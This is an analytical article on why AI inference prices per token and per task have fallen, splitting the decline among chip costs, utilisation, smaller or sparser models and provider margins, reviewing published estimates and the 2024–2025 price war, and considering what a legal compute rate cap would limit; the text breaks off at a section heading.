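# Separating hardware, algorithmic and pricing causes of falling AI inference cost

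## What makes up the price of a token, and what a compute rate cap limits

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output. Companies sell it by the token, the unit of text that language models read and write. A word averages between one and two tokens, according to *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an analysis for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Companies quote prices in dollars per million tokens and usually charge more for the text the model writes than for the text the customer sends. Since OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public in November 2021, the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen several-fold a year.

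Token prices have fallen because chips do more arithmetic per dollar, serving software keeps them busier, competition thins the provider's margin, and newer models need fewer arithmetic operations to reach the same score. The cause doesn't matter to a buyer, but it might to a regulator who wants to restrain AI by limiting how many operations per second a system may perform. Using a smaller model reduces the number of operations, but cutting the margin doesn't change it.

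### Operations per token

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values come from training. To process a token, a chip turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one table after another. The chip uses each weight once, multiplying it by one number from the list and adding the result to a running total, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, needs about 140 billion FLOP for each token it reads or writes.

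Many recent models use only part of their weights on each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, designers divide the feedforward layers, which hold most of the weights, into separate blocks or "experts", and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token. The rule of two then applies to the active parameters, meaning the weights that the token actually passes through. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the count as:

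active parameters = attention parameters + (feedforward parameters ÷ s) + unembedding parameters

Here s is the total number of experts divided by the number active at once, and the unembedding parameters turn the model's final numbers back into a choice of token. If a model has 160 billion feedforward parameters in 16 experts, with two active at a time, and 10 billion other parameters, then s is 8 and 30 billion of the model's 170 billion parameters are active. A token then takes about 60 billion FLOP, instead of the 340 billion it would take if all the parameters were active.

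The rule leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with every earlier token in its context. Attention runs in parallel units, or heads. For each earlier token, a head multiplies two short lists of numbers together to score how relevant that token is, then adds a weighted copy of a third list to its result. If each list holds d numbers, the scoring takes 2d operations and the adding another 2d. Summed over the whole model, the extra cost of one new token is

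4 × layers × heads × d × context length.

Attention takes more computation as the context grows, while the work done with the weights stays the same. In a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads of 128 numbers each, which is roughly the shape of Meta's 70-billion-parameter models, attention adds about 2.6 million FLOP for every earlier token. With 1,000 tokens of context, that adds 2% to the 140 billion FLOP needed for the weights. At around 53,000 tokens, attention takes as many operations as all the weights together. A long document or a long run by an AI agent can therefore double the operations per token without any change in the parameter count.

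### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

The time a chip takes to process a token depends on how fast it can fetch the model's weights from memory, as well as on the number of operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and read about 3.3 trillion bytes per second. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, so its weights take up 16 billion bytes. The H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to fetch them all once, but only 16 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. If it fetched every weight to process a single token, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

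Prompt reading mostly avoids this problem because the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to every token. For a 3,000-token prompt, the arithmetic takes about 48 milliseconds at peak speed, while fetching the weights takes the same 5 milliseconds as before, so arithmetic limits the speed.

A model generates its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For a single user, the chip must read all the weights from memory again for each token, so memory bandwidth, the speed of those reads, limits how fast the answer is generated. This helps explain why providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, even though both require about the same number of operations per token.

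Providers reduce the waste by serving many users in one batch, so that a single pass through the weights yields one new token for each of them. In the simplest case, one chip and short contexts, Erdil takes the chip time per token to be the larger of two quantities:

- memory time: bytes of weights ÷ (batch size × memory bandwidth)
- arithmetic time: 2N ÷ peak FLOP/s

A bigger batch reduces the memory time per token but not the arithmetic time. On an H100 with two-byte weights, the two are equal at a batch of about 300 requests. Beyond that, a larger batch makes users wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

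Real services often fall short of this ideal. Each conversation has its own store of intermediate results for the tokens so far (the KV cache), and the chip must read it again for every new token. Users generally share the model's weights but not this cache, so with long contexts, generating tokens can remain limited by memory even in large batches. Models that run across several chips also send data between them. Erdil shows that this traffic grows with the batch, so a provider that wants fast answers will often choose a smaller batch and accept a higher cost. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test by Zhuang and colleagues in which cost fell 2.6-fold when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48 on Nvidia A800 chips, although batching does not change the number of operations each token requires.

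### The price identity

These quantities fit together in one equation:

**price per task = tokens per task × operations per token × cost per operation performed × (1 + markup on cost)**

This breakdown is true by definition and explains nothing by itself. It helps track price changes because any change in the price of a task must appear in at least one of the four terms. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) similarly breaks the price of inference into components that include FLOP per dollar and the number of "effective" parameters per actual parameter.

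The cost of an operation divides further:

cost per operation performed = chip cost per peak operation ÷ utilisation

Chip cost per peak operation is a chip's cost per second, with its purchase price spread over its working life, divided by its rated peak FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that peak which the chip achieves in service. The effects of memory, batches and traffic between chips described in the previous section all enter the price through utilisation. If a new chip has the same peak FLOP/s as its predecessor but faster memory, the gain appears as higher utilisation, even though the software has not improved. An estimate of hardware progress based only on peak FLOP/s per dollar therefore omits this gain.

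The markup is the provider's margin divided by its cost, and it is negative when the provider sells below cost. Outsiders can seldom observe it. Erdil compared his cost model with what hosts charged in 2024 for Llama 3 8B and 70B, assuming a rental rate of $2 per H100 per hour, and concluded that prices appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips. Any host can compete to serve these open-weight models, so the result is weak evidence of the markup on a model that only its developer sells. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, points out that caching, batch tiers, committed-use discounts and enterprise agreements can all push the prices customers pay below list prices, and that the public record does not show enterprise discounts.

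The terms do not move independently. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its V3 model with a form of attention that stores a compressed cache. By Erdil's account, this quadruples the arithmetic of attention, because each head works with lists of 512 numbers instead of 128, but the chip reads far less from memory. Operations per token and utilisation both rise. When memory is the bottleneck, the token gets cheaper even though it takes more operations to produce.

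An example with invented numbers shows how the terms combine. A chip costs $3.60 an hour, or a tenth of a cent per second, and its peak is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a peak operation costs $10⁻¹⁸. At 20% utilisation an operation actually performed costs five times that. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 200 billion operations per token, which brings the cost to $1 per million tokens. The provider doubles this to $2. A task that takes 2,000 tokens then sells for $0.004. A year later every term has changed:

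| Term | Year 1 | Year 2 | Effect on price | Contribution in logs | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 2,000 | 2,500 | up 1.25× | −0.22 | −14% |
| Operations per token | 200 billion | 80 billion | down 2.5× | 0.92 | 57% |
| Chip cost per peak operation | $1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | $0.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | down 1.25× | 0.22 | 14% |
| Utilisation | 20% | 32% | down 1.6× | 0.47 | 29% |
| 1 + markup | 2.0 | 1.6 | down 1.25× | 0.22 | 14% |
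| **Price per task** | **$0.0040** | **$0.0008** | **down 5×** | **1.61** | **100%** |

Multiplying the yearly factors (2.5 × 1.25 × 1.6 × 1.25) gives a 6.25-fold fall in the price per token. Dividing by 1.25 to account for longer answers leaves a fivefold fall in the price per task. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so it is natural to state each term's share of the fall as its share of the total logarithm.

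Each change's share in dollars would depend on the order in which the changes happened. Here, the cheaper chips and better utilisation together halve the cost per operation. That halving saves $0.0020 per task if it comes before the other changes, but $0.0008 if it comes last. In natural logarithms, it counts for 0.69 either way.

Economists often report yearly changes as natural logarithms. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a fall of 0.51 a year in logs, which is about 40%, or a factor of 1.7. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts a factor of 3.22 a year into a log rate of 1.17.

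We rarely know every term in a real case, but knowing even two can be informative. Suppose a new model matches an older one's score on a test with an eighth of the tokens, and the whole test costs a quarter as much. The average price of a token has then doubled, so someone who followed only token prices would have concluded that inference was getting more expensive. A price cut on an existing model isolates different terms. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens in the summer of 2026. If the model behind the name stayed the same, so did its operations per token, and the whole fivefold fall came from cheaper operations or a lower markup.

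### What a compute rate cap limits

A compute rate cap is a legal limit, stated in FLOP/s, on how fast an AI system may compute during inference. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, proposed one in 2025 in *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, as part of a plan to prevent AI far beyond human ability. The limit would start at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and models running above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would have to be reported. A separate cap would limit the total number of operations used to produce any output. By Aguirre's rough conversion, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is about 1,000 H100 chips doing inference, so the rate limit would equal about 100,000 chips. The United States had a similar but looser reporting duty under a 2023 executive order, since rescinded.

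Under such a cap, the number of tasks a system can complete per second depends on the operations each task takes, which is tokens per task multiplied by operations per token. In the invented example, a task takes 400 trillion operations in the first year and 200 trillion in the second, so a system running at exactly 10²⁰ FLOP/s could complete 250,000 tasks per second in the first year and 500,000 in the second. The price falls fivefold while the work possible under the cap doubles. On a logarithmic scale, 43% of the price fall therefore comes from changes that also allow more work under the cap. Better utilisation would also allow more work if the law counted the rated speed of the chips instead of the operations they perform.

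Cheaper chips and lower profit margins let more organisations afford a system that runs at the compute rate cap, but they don't increase the amount of work that system can do. Aguirre concedes that cheaper hardware will make caps harder to maintain and that better algorithms may require lower caps.

### Published rates of decline

How much these effects could matter depends on how fast prices are falling, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The two oldest in common use track the price of a token. Appenzeller found the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. In November 2021 that was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens, and three years later it was Llama 3.2 3B, at $0.06. For a score of 83, the price fell 62-fold between March 2023 and November 2024, or about 12× a year.

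Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, applied the same idea to six benchmarks in 2025 and found that prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40× a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, beat its score at $0.12 per million tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the data run from April 2023 to March 2025, and the steepest falls came in the last year of that period. Epoch AI doubted whether those falls would persist.

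Both results rely on prices from before most of today's models existed, and neither accounts for how many tokens a model uses. That omission matters more for reasoning models, which write long intermediate steps before they answer.

Later estimates also account for the number of tokens used. In *The Price of Progress*, an MIT FutureTech study revised in March 2026, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price and found that the cost fell 5× to 10× a year. They attribute the difference from Epoch AI's earlier range to counting tokens, a later start date that excludes the first rapid price cuts, and a much larger sample of models. Epoch AI's newer estimate, in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), is 13× a year.

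| Source | Fall per year | In logs | What it measures | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller (a16z, 2024) | about 10× | 2.3 | Cheapest price per token at a fixed MMLU score, 2021–2024 | History |
| Epoch AI (2025) | 9× to 900× | 2.2 to 6.8 | Price per token at fixed scores on six benchmarks, 2023–2025 | History |
| Gundlach and colleagues (MIT FutureTech, 2025, revised 2026) | 5× to 10× | 1.6 to 2.3 | Price of running a whole benchmark at a fixed score, April 2024 to November 2025 | Current |
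| Roodman (Epoch AI, September 2026) | 13× | 2.6 | Cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, since 2023 | Current |

All four rates describe the cheap end of the market and apply to a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model whenever one appears. Zhu reports a fall of 0.51 a year in logs, far slower than any rate in the table, from a regression on list prices per token across benchmarked models of every quality from January 2025 to July 2026. Over the same months, an index that tracked each existing model's own price fell by about 7% a year, so customers who stayed with the same model saw almost none of the decline.

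## The view that better algorithms explain most of the fall

Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of the thousandfold fall in price that Appenzeller found between 2021 and 2024. If a dollar buys 30% to 50% more computing power each year, an operation becomes 2.2 to 3.4 times cheaper in three years, which leaves a factor of roughly 300 or more to explain. For margins to explain the rest, OpenAI would have had to sell GPT-3 at about 300 times what it cost to serve. Smaller models are a more likely explanation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 3B matched its score in 2024 with about 3 billion.

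Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out in *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* that competition can shrink margins only until prices reach the competitive level, whereas technical innovation could plausibly continue for longer. Someone who thinks algorithms explain most of the fall therefore has more reason to expect it to continue.

In this debate, "algorithms" means almost any technical gain that doesn't come from the chip. Some of these gains let a smaller model reach the same score. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), or train it on far more data than its size would normally call for (overtraining). They can also build a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (37 billion of 671 billion in DeepSeek's version). *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) treats this design as the core mechanism behind falling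 prices. Other gains make a model of a given size cheaper to run. Hosts can store the weights in fewer bits (quantisation) or have a small model draft tokens for the large one to check (speculative sampling).

### The MIT decomposition

Gundlach and colleagues offer the most direct estimate of how much algorithms contribute. They collected token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks the price and performance of AI models, and took the lowest price any provider charged for each model. They then used the scores and token counts in Epoch AI's benchmark records to calculate the price of running each model on the whole benchmark.

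Their largest sample covers GPQA Diamond, with 138 price points for 93 models between April 2024 and November 2025. A model whose price changed appears more than once. They repeated the analysis on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software faults. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

**log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error**

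where the logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score. A β₂ of −1.67, for example, means that the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The logit stretches the scale near its ends, so that raising a score from 75% to 90% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 75%. Gundlach and colleagues use it because earlier studies found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as developers spend more compute on training.

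Their main results cover only models on the price-performance frontier. They drop a model if an earlier one scored higher and cost less, because a buyer looking for value would not normally choose the later model.

To isolate the effect of algorithms, they rerun the regression on open-weight models alone. Competition between hosts should keep these models' prices close to the cost of serving them, so a fall in price should reflect a fall in cost. They then remove the effect of cheaper chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 30% a year. The table shows the yearly fall in price at each stage, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

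| Frontier models | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Open-weight models, after hardware | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |

On SWE-bench Verified, the price across all models fell 4.7× a year. But with only 13 frontier points, the interval runs from 0.7× to 32×, so the data can't rule out rising prices. Gundlach and colleagues have no open-weight trend for software engineering because nearly all the models Epoch AI tested on this benchmark were closed.

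Taking logarithms turns these factors into shares of the total fall. On GPQA Diamond, the price for all models fell by 1.67 a year in natural logs. Restricting the sample to open-weight models reduces this to 1.53, and removing the effect of hardware leaves 1.17. Algorithms therefore account for 70% of the fall, hardware for 21% and margins for 9%. On AIME, the total fall is 2.46, of which 1.19 remains after both adjustments. Algorithms account for 48% of that fall, hardware for 15% and margins for 37%.

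The two residuals are almost identical, at 3.2× and 3.3× a year, which counts in the method's favour. Algorithms account for a smaller share of the fall on AIME because the price for all models fell faster there, while the open-weight trend was about the same. The agreement is weaker evidence than two separate studies would be, because both estimates use many of the same models at the same token prices.

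The intervals are also wide. On GPQA Diamond, the residual compounds to a gain of anywhere from 2.4-fold to 46-fold over two years. The contribution from margins is even less certain because it is the gap between two noisy estimates. If the errors in the two AIME regressions were independent, the 90% interval for that gap would run from about 0.8× to 8× a year. Margins might then have contributed nothing, or more than algorithms did. The two samples share some models, so the true interval is probably narrower, but the 37% is still a rough figure.

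Some of the gap may also come from closed developers making faster technical progress on mathematics than open-weight developers, rather than from margins. Gundlach and colleagues reply that open-weight models lag the best closed models by a few months, so the two groups should improve at about the same rate. This holds if the lag stayed constant during the 19 months they studied.

### Correcting the hardware adjustment

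The adjustment for hardware contains an arithmetic error. The 30% comes from an Epoch AI series and is an increase in performance per inflation-adjusted dollar for leading data-centre chips, including the cost of the server around them. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a 30% fall in cost and multiply the yearly price factor by 0.7. But if a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power, the same computation costs 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77%, of what it did, a fall of 23%.

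Dividing by 1.3 raises the algorithmic residual to 3.5× a year on GPQA Diamond (1.7 to 7.4) and 3.6× on AIME (1.5 to 8.7), so the error slightly understated the contribution of algorithms.

The published figures are close to what newer hardware data imply. Multiplying by 0.7 assumes that performance per dollar grows by 43% a year, and Epoch AI now estimates 49% for chips sold between 2023 and 2025. Dividing by 1.49 instead gives a residual of 3.1× on both benchmarks.

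| Benchmark and hardware adjustment | Algorithms | Hardware | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, as published (× 0.7) | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| GPQA Diamond, 30% a year (÷ 1.3) | 76% | 16% | 9% |
| GPQA Diamond, 49% a year (÷ 1.49) | 68% | 24% | 9% |
| Mock AIME, as published (× 0.7) | 48% | 15% | 37% |
| Mock AIME, 30% a year (÷ 1.3) | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| Mock AIME, 49% a year (÷ 1.49) | 47% | 16% | 37% |

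Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding. Switching between the hardware rates changes the algorithmic share by at most eight percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the regressions. But both rates are based on peak performance, so any saving from faster memory stays in the residual and counts as an algorithmic gain.

### Models off the frontier

The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues include every open-weight model with a GPQA Diamond score, the price falls by only 1.2× a year (0.6 to 2.4). Their hardware adjustment reduces this to 0.85×, so a given score became slightly more expensive after accounting for cheaper chips. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives 0.93×. The corresponding AIME figures support the algorithmic view better, at 2.7× before their hardware adjustment and 1.9× after it.

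Even the 1.2× may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues found that the prices of some models rose, generally because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. They excluded these increases, reasoning that technology has not regressed when a host drops an old model. That is sensible, but it leaves the sample with price cuts on existing models and no price rises.

The paper attributes the typical open-weight model's apparent lack of progress to developers having many aims besides a low-cost score on one benchmark, such as fast responses or abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. In their earlier post, Gundlach and colleagues had found the same pattern but wrote that they did "not quite know why" it should appear in a competitive market. They suspected that some models traded general knowledge for coding ability, but adding a coding benchmark to the regression didn't explain much.

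The rule for choosing frontier models also steepens the trend by itself. An overpriced model from April 2024 stays in the sample because there is no earlier model to beat it, while an equally overpriced model from 2025 drops out. Even if developers made no progress and released the same mix of well-priced and overpriced models every month, the sample would include both kinds from the first month but later mostly models that set new price lows for their performance, so the regression would show falling prices. The rule also favours models that happened to do better on GPQA Diamond than their general ability would predict.

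The figure of 3× a year is best read as the rate among the best-value models, probably with some upward bias from the selection effect. A defender of the algorithmic view can fairly answer that technical progress is about the best available method, and that a wasteful new model doesn't make an efficient one worse. A buyer who can switch freely does get the frontier price. These points justify looking at the frontier, but they don't remove the selection effect.

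The rate of price decline also varies with the benchmark score. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and fitted a separate trend to the cheapest models in each. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. Chips became cheaper at the same rate for both, so hardware explains a smaller share of the faster fall. If hardware price-performance improved by 30% a year, hardware accounts for about half of the fall in the lowest band and 8% in the highest.

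Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have done more to cut the cost of the stronger models. They also see signs of competition among models scoring between 40% and 60%, where the overall price dropped suddenly but the open-weight price did not. Closed developers cutting their margins could explain the difference. The 70% share for algorithms on GPQA Diamond therefore averages over quite different cases.

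### Whether open-weight prices follow cost

The method depends on open-weight prices moving with the cost of serving. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) give some reason to expect this in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, they found that the number of companies serving models grew rapidly and that open-weight models cost 90% less than closed ones of similar intelligence.

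Hosts still seem to charge well above their costs. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that the host Fireworks AI has a gross margin of about 50%, so customers pay about twice the direct cost. Sacra's estimate for Together AI, another large host, is about 45%, although that company earns most of its revenue by renting out chips. Both figures are company-wide averages. Gundlach and colleagues record the price of the cheapest host for a given model, and that host probably earns a lower margin on that model.

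However high the hosts' margin is, it biases the estimate only if it changes. If hosts charge twice their cost in both 2024 and 2025, the price falls at the same rate as the cost. But if they went from charging 2 times their cost to 1.5 times over the 19 months of the study, competition would have lowered prices by 1.2× a year, and the corrected residual on GPQA Diamond would shrink from 3.5× to about 3.0×. Sacra's estimates cover only one point in time, so we can't use them to check whether the margin changed.

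A host's costs also include other companies' margins. Mandaro and Palazzolo of The Information report that hosts generally rent their chips from the large cloud companies, and that this has held down some hosts' gross margins. If the cloud companies accept a lower margin on rentals, the host's costs fall and its prices may too. Under the MIT method, the resulting price drop would count as algorithmic progress, because the method corrects only for the purchase price of chips.

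Even strong competition might not push prices down to cost. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes an auction in which the cheapest provider that meets a quality standard wins the customer's query and is paid the second-lowest bid. The winner's average margin settles at the gap between its own cost and the next-cheapest provider's. In the paper's experiments, this margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the quality required. A host with a large technical lead could keep much of its saving as profit until a rival caught up, so prices may fall later than costs.

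A reader of the earlier post raised two more doubts. Hosts may charge a single price for a service tuned for quick responses. Slower service in larger batches could then cost less than any listed price, and the true efficiency trend might be steeper. Small hosts might also keep prices above cost to signal quality, or to attract customers who will later buy more profitable services. The reader asked whether anyone had checked by measuring the same models on consumer chips.

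Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many hosts probably set prices for quick service. They hoped that taking the lowest price among hosts would reduce the problem, or at least select hosts that make consistent choices. They knew of no measurements on consumer chips and recommended Erdil's cost model as a theoretical guide. This doesn't settle how far prices are from costs, but as with margins, the trend would be wrong only if hosts' habits changed during the period.

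Growing demand is perhaps a more serious problem, since a host with more customers can fill larger batches. If its traffic grew sixfold in a year, the saving that Zhuang and colleagues measured would let it cut prices by nearly as much as the whole algorithmic residual, without any new technique. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that large providers may have such economies of scale, but believe these economies have little effect on the cheap open-weight hosts.

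### Pricing old and new models on one date

The earlier post deals with hardware differently. Gundlach and colleagues collected the prices of old and new models at roughly the same time, mostly in May 2025. By then, hosts were running all of them on current chips, so hardware should not cause a price difference between an old model and a new one with the same score, and no correction is needed.

They again took the lowest price from any host of each open-weight model, this time averaging input and output token prices at a three-to-one ratio. They measured quality with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. First, they divided the models into three score bands and tracked the record-low price in each. Prices fell between 7× and 28× a year, with a geometric mean of 11.8×. They also ran a regression on all models scoring between 40% and 70%, which showed prices falling about 3× a year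 for output tokens and about 4× for the three-to-one average. They therefore give a full range of 3× to 12× a year.

Much of this spread again comes from the choice of models, since the higher figure uses only record-low prices. The lower figure is more useful because it doesn't depend on picking out the frontier. It also seems to support the algorithmic view much more strongly than the paper's 1.2× for all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond. The post tracks the price per token, while the paper tracks the price of running a whole benchmark, which also rises if answers get longer. This probably explains some of the gap, but it's hard to say how much because the benchmarks and dates also differ.

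Using a single date introduces its own bias. If the cheapest hosts have already stopped offering an old model, its remaining price is higher than it used to be, and progress since its release looks faster than it was. The paper reports price rises of this kind. The comparison can also understate progress. When a host improves its serving software, the prices of old and new models can fall together, so the comparison leaves out that gain along with hardware improvements. The remaining price difference should mostly reflect differences between the models themselves.

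After a reader pointed out that Epoch AI's rates vary widely between benchmarks, the authors ran their code on GPQA, SciCode and Humanity's Last Exam. The results were broadly similar but much noisier. On GPQA, the fast decline in the top band came from only two models.

### Checks from energy use and training

Energy measurements are not affected by profit margins. For *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models on about a million questions and recorded the power each chip drew. The models were small enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers divided each model's average accuracy by its average power use, and this ratio improved 5.3-fold from the best local model and chip of 2023 to the best of 2025. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware.

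The 3.1× gain in *Intelligence per Watt* covers two years, which makes it about 1.8× a year. One caption in the paper gives the period as 16 months, which would make the rate 2.3× a year. Gundlach and colleagues describe the gain as similar to their own estimate of 3× a year. Both annual rates are within their study's wide intervals, but clearly below its central estimate.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the 3.1× is a ratio of two success rates, not a saving in energy. Mixtral 8x7B, the best local model of 2023, handled 23.2% of the questions successfully, and GPT-OSS-120B handled 71.3% in 2025. The MIT study instead holds the score constant and measures how much cheaper it has become to reach that score. A success rate that starts at 23.2% can't grow more than 4.3-fold, however cheap models get. Converting one measure into the other would require knowing how much energy a 2025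 model needs to match the 2023 score, which can't be worked out from the 3.1×.

The same experiments show that the split between models and hardware depends on the unit. Measured by accuracy per joule, the total gain is 18×, of which models contribute 3.1× and hardware 5.9×. Newer chips finish each answer sooner, so energy per answer falls faster than power does. On a log scale, better models account for 68% of the gain per watt but only 39% of the gain per joule. Energy per answer is closer to what a host pays for. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared an Nvidia workstation card with an Apple M4 Max, each answering one question at a time, which is very different from a data centre serving large batches.

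Estimates from research on training are closer to the 3× figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7× a year. For image classification, the fall was 2.5× a year. These studies count operations, so profit margins and chip prices don't affect their results.

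However, the same paper cites a much lower estimate from another study led by Gundlach. That team retrained older designs with and without certain innovations, and found that most of the gains grew with the amount of compute used for training. Gains that didn't depend on scale came to only 2.6-fold over 11 years. If this is right, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on how much compute developers use for training.

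A developer can also lower inference costs more directly by spending more on training a small model so that it matches a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that increasing training compute by 10 to 100 times can cut inference compute by about a factor of ten. This saving comes from a larger training budget and doesn't require a better algorithm, but the MIT method doesn't separate it from savings due to better algorithms.

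Because of these problems, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the 3.2× from GPQA Diamond only half the weight in its estimate, noting that it comes from "a sliver of open models" over a short period. The three training estimates share the other half. The combined rate is 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. At that rate, algorithms would explain about 55% of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond and 37% on AIME.

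## The view that pricing and competition explain much of the fall

If algorithms improve at 2.5× a year and chips improve at Epoch AI's newer rate, together they leave about a fifth of the price fall on GPQA Diamond unexplained, and nearly half of the fall on AIME. Sellers' pricing decisions could account for the remainder. A company can change a price overnight without changing the model or the chips, and some of the steepest cuts came within weeks of a rival's launch.

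### The price war of 2024

OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $10 for GPT-4 Turbo that November. In May 2024 it released GPT-4o, which performed about as well as GPT-4, at $5. DeepSeek began selling its V2 model the same month at $0.14. Within about two weeks, Alibaba had cut the price of one existing model by 97% and Baidu had made two of its models free. In July, OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini at $0.15, one cent above DeepSeek's price.

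The Chinese cuts are the clearest sign from this period that commercial decisions move prices. No new chip or software could have lowered Alibaba's costs by 97% in two weeks. The company must have cut its margin, sold at a loss or passed on savings it had been keeping.

OpenAI's prices are harder to interpret because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were new models and probably needed fewer operations than GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 was a mixture-of-experts model, which made it cheap to run for its size. So a technical advance probably helped start the price war, and rivals then had to respond whether or not their own costs had fallen.

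Mingdeng Du of Wuhan University tried to date the change statistically in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, using 62 prices of well-known models from 2020 to 2026. Du used a Chow test, which fits one price trend before a given date and another after it, then measures how much better the two trends fit than a single one. Du tried every candidate date and found the largest improvement at 1 May 2024, with a test statistic of 5.74 and a p-value of 0.005. Du concludes that technology drove prices before that date and competition did afterwards.

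The p-value is too low, because it applies to a date chosen in advance. Searching through many dates and keeping the best one makes a high statistic more likely by chance. The econometrician Donald Andrews published thresholds for searches of this kind. For a test like Du's, the 5% threshold is about 5.9, and the result falls just short of it. Even a statistically significant result would only show when the trend changed, because a wave of smaller models in May 2024 would change it in the same way as a wave of margin cuts.

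Du also estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in three years, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% in 18 months. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. Du estimated these shares from proxies because sales volumes were not available, but they are consistent with sellers losing pricing power.

### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

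DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI was charging $15 for its own reasoning model, o1. Du argues that o1's price reflected market power, because R1's price was 96% lower and no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive.

That argument only works if DeepSeek was making money at $0.55. A few weeks later, DeepSeek published figures in an overview of its V3 and R1 serving system. Over one day, the system used an average of about 227 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. Renting those chips at $2 per hour each would have cost $87,072. If DeepSeek had sold every token at R1's list price, it would have earned $562,027, or 6.5 times as much. Its real income was far lower, because V3 was cheaper, many people used the app for free and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. But the list price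 was well above the cost of the chips, so a subsidy does not explain R1's low price.

The argument also depends on how many operations o1 needed, and OpenAI has never published the model's size. R1 has 37 billion active parameters. If OpenAI served o1 as efficiently as DeepSeek served R1, and DeepSeek made no profit, o1 would have needed about a trillion active parameters to cost $15 to serve. Allowing for DeepSeek's theoretical margin raises that to more than six trillion. OpenAI may have used its chips less efficiently, but it is hard to believe that cost explains the whole 27-fold gap. This is probably the strongest single example for the pricing view.

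R1's arrival did not end high prices for reasoning models, however. Du calculated the ratio of reasoning models' prices to those of other models in each quarter. It was 83 in the third quarter of 2024, 19 in the fourth, 0.5 in early 2025 and 23 in the next quarter. The 0.5 reflects R1's price, and the 23 reflects the price of OpenAI's o3, which cost $10. OpenAI had therefore lowered the price of its leading reasoning model by a third after DeepSeek undercut it by 96%.

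### Why a residual computed from prices includes margins

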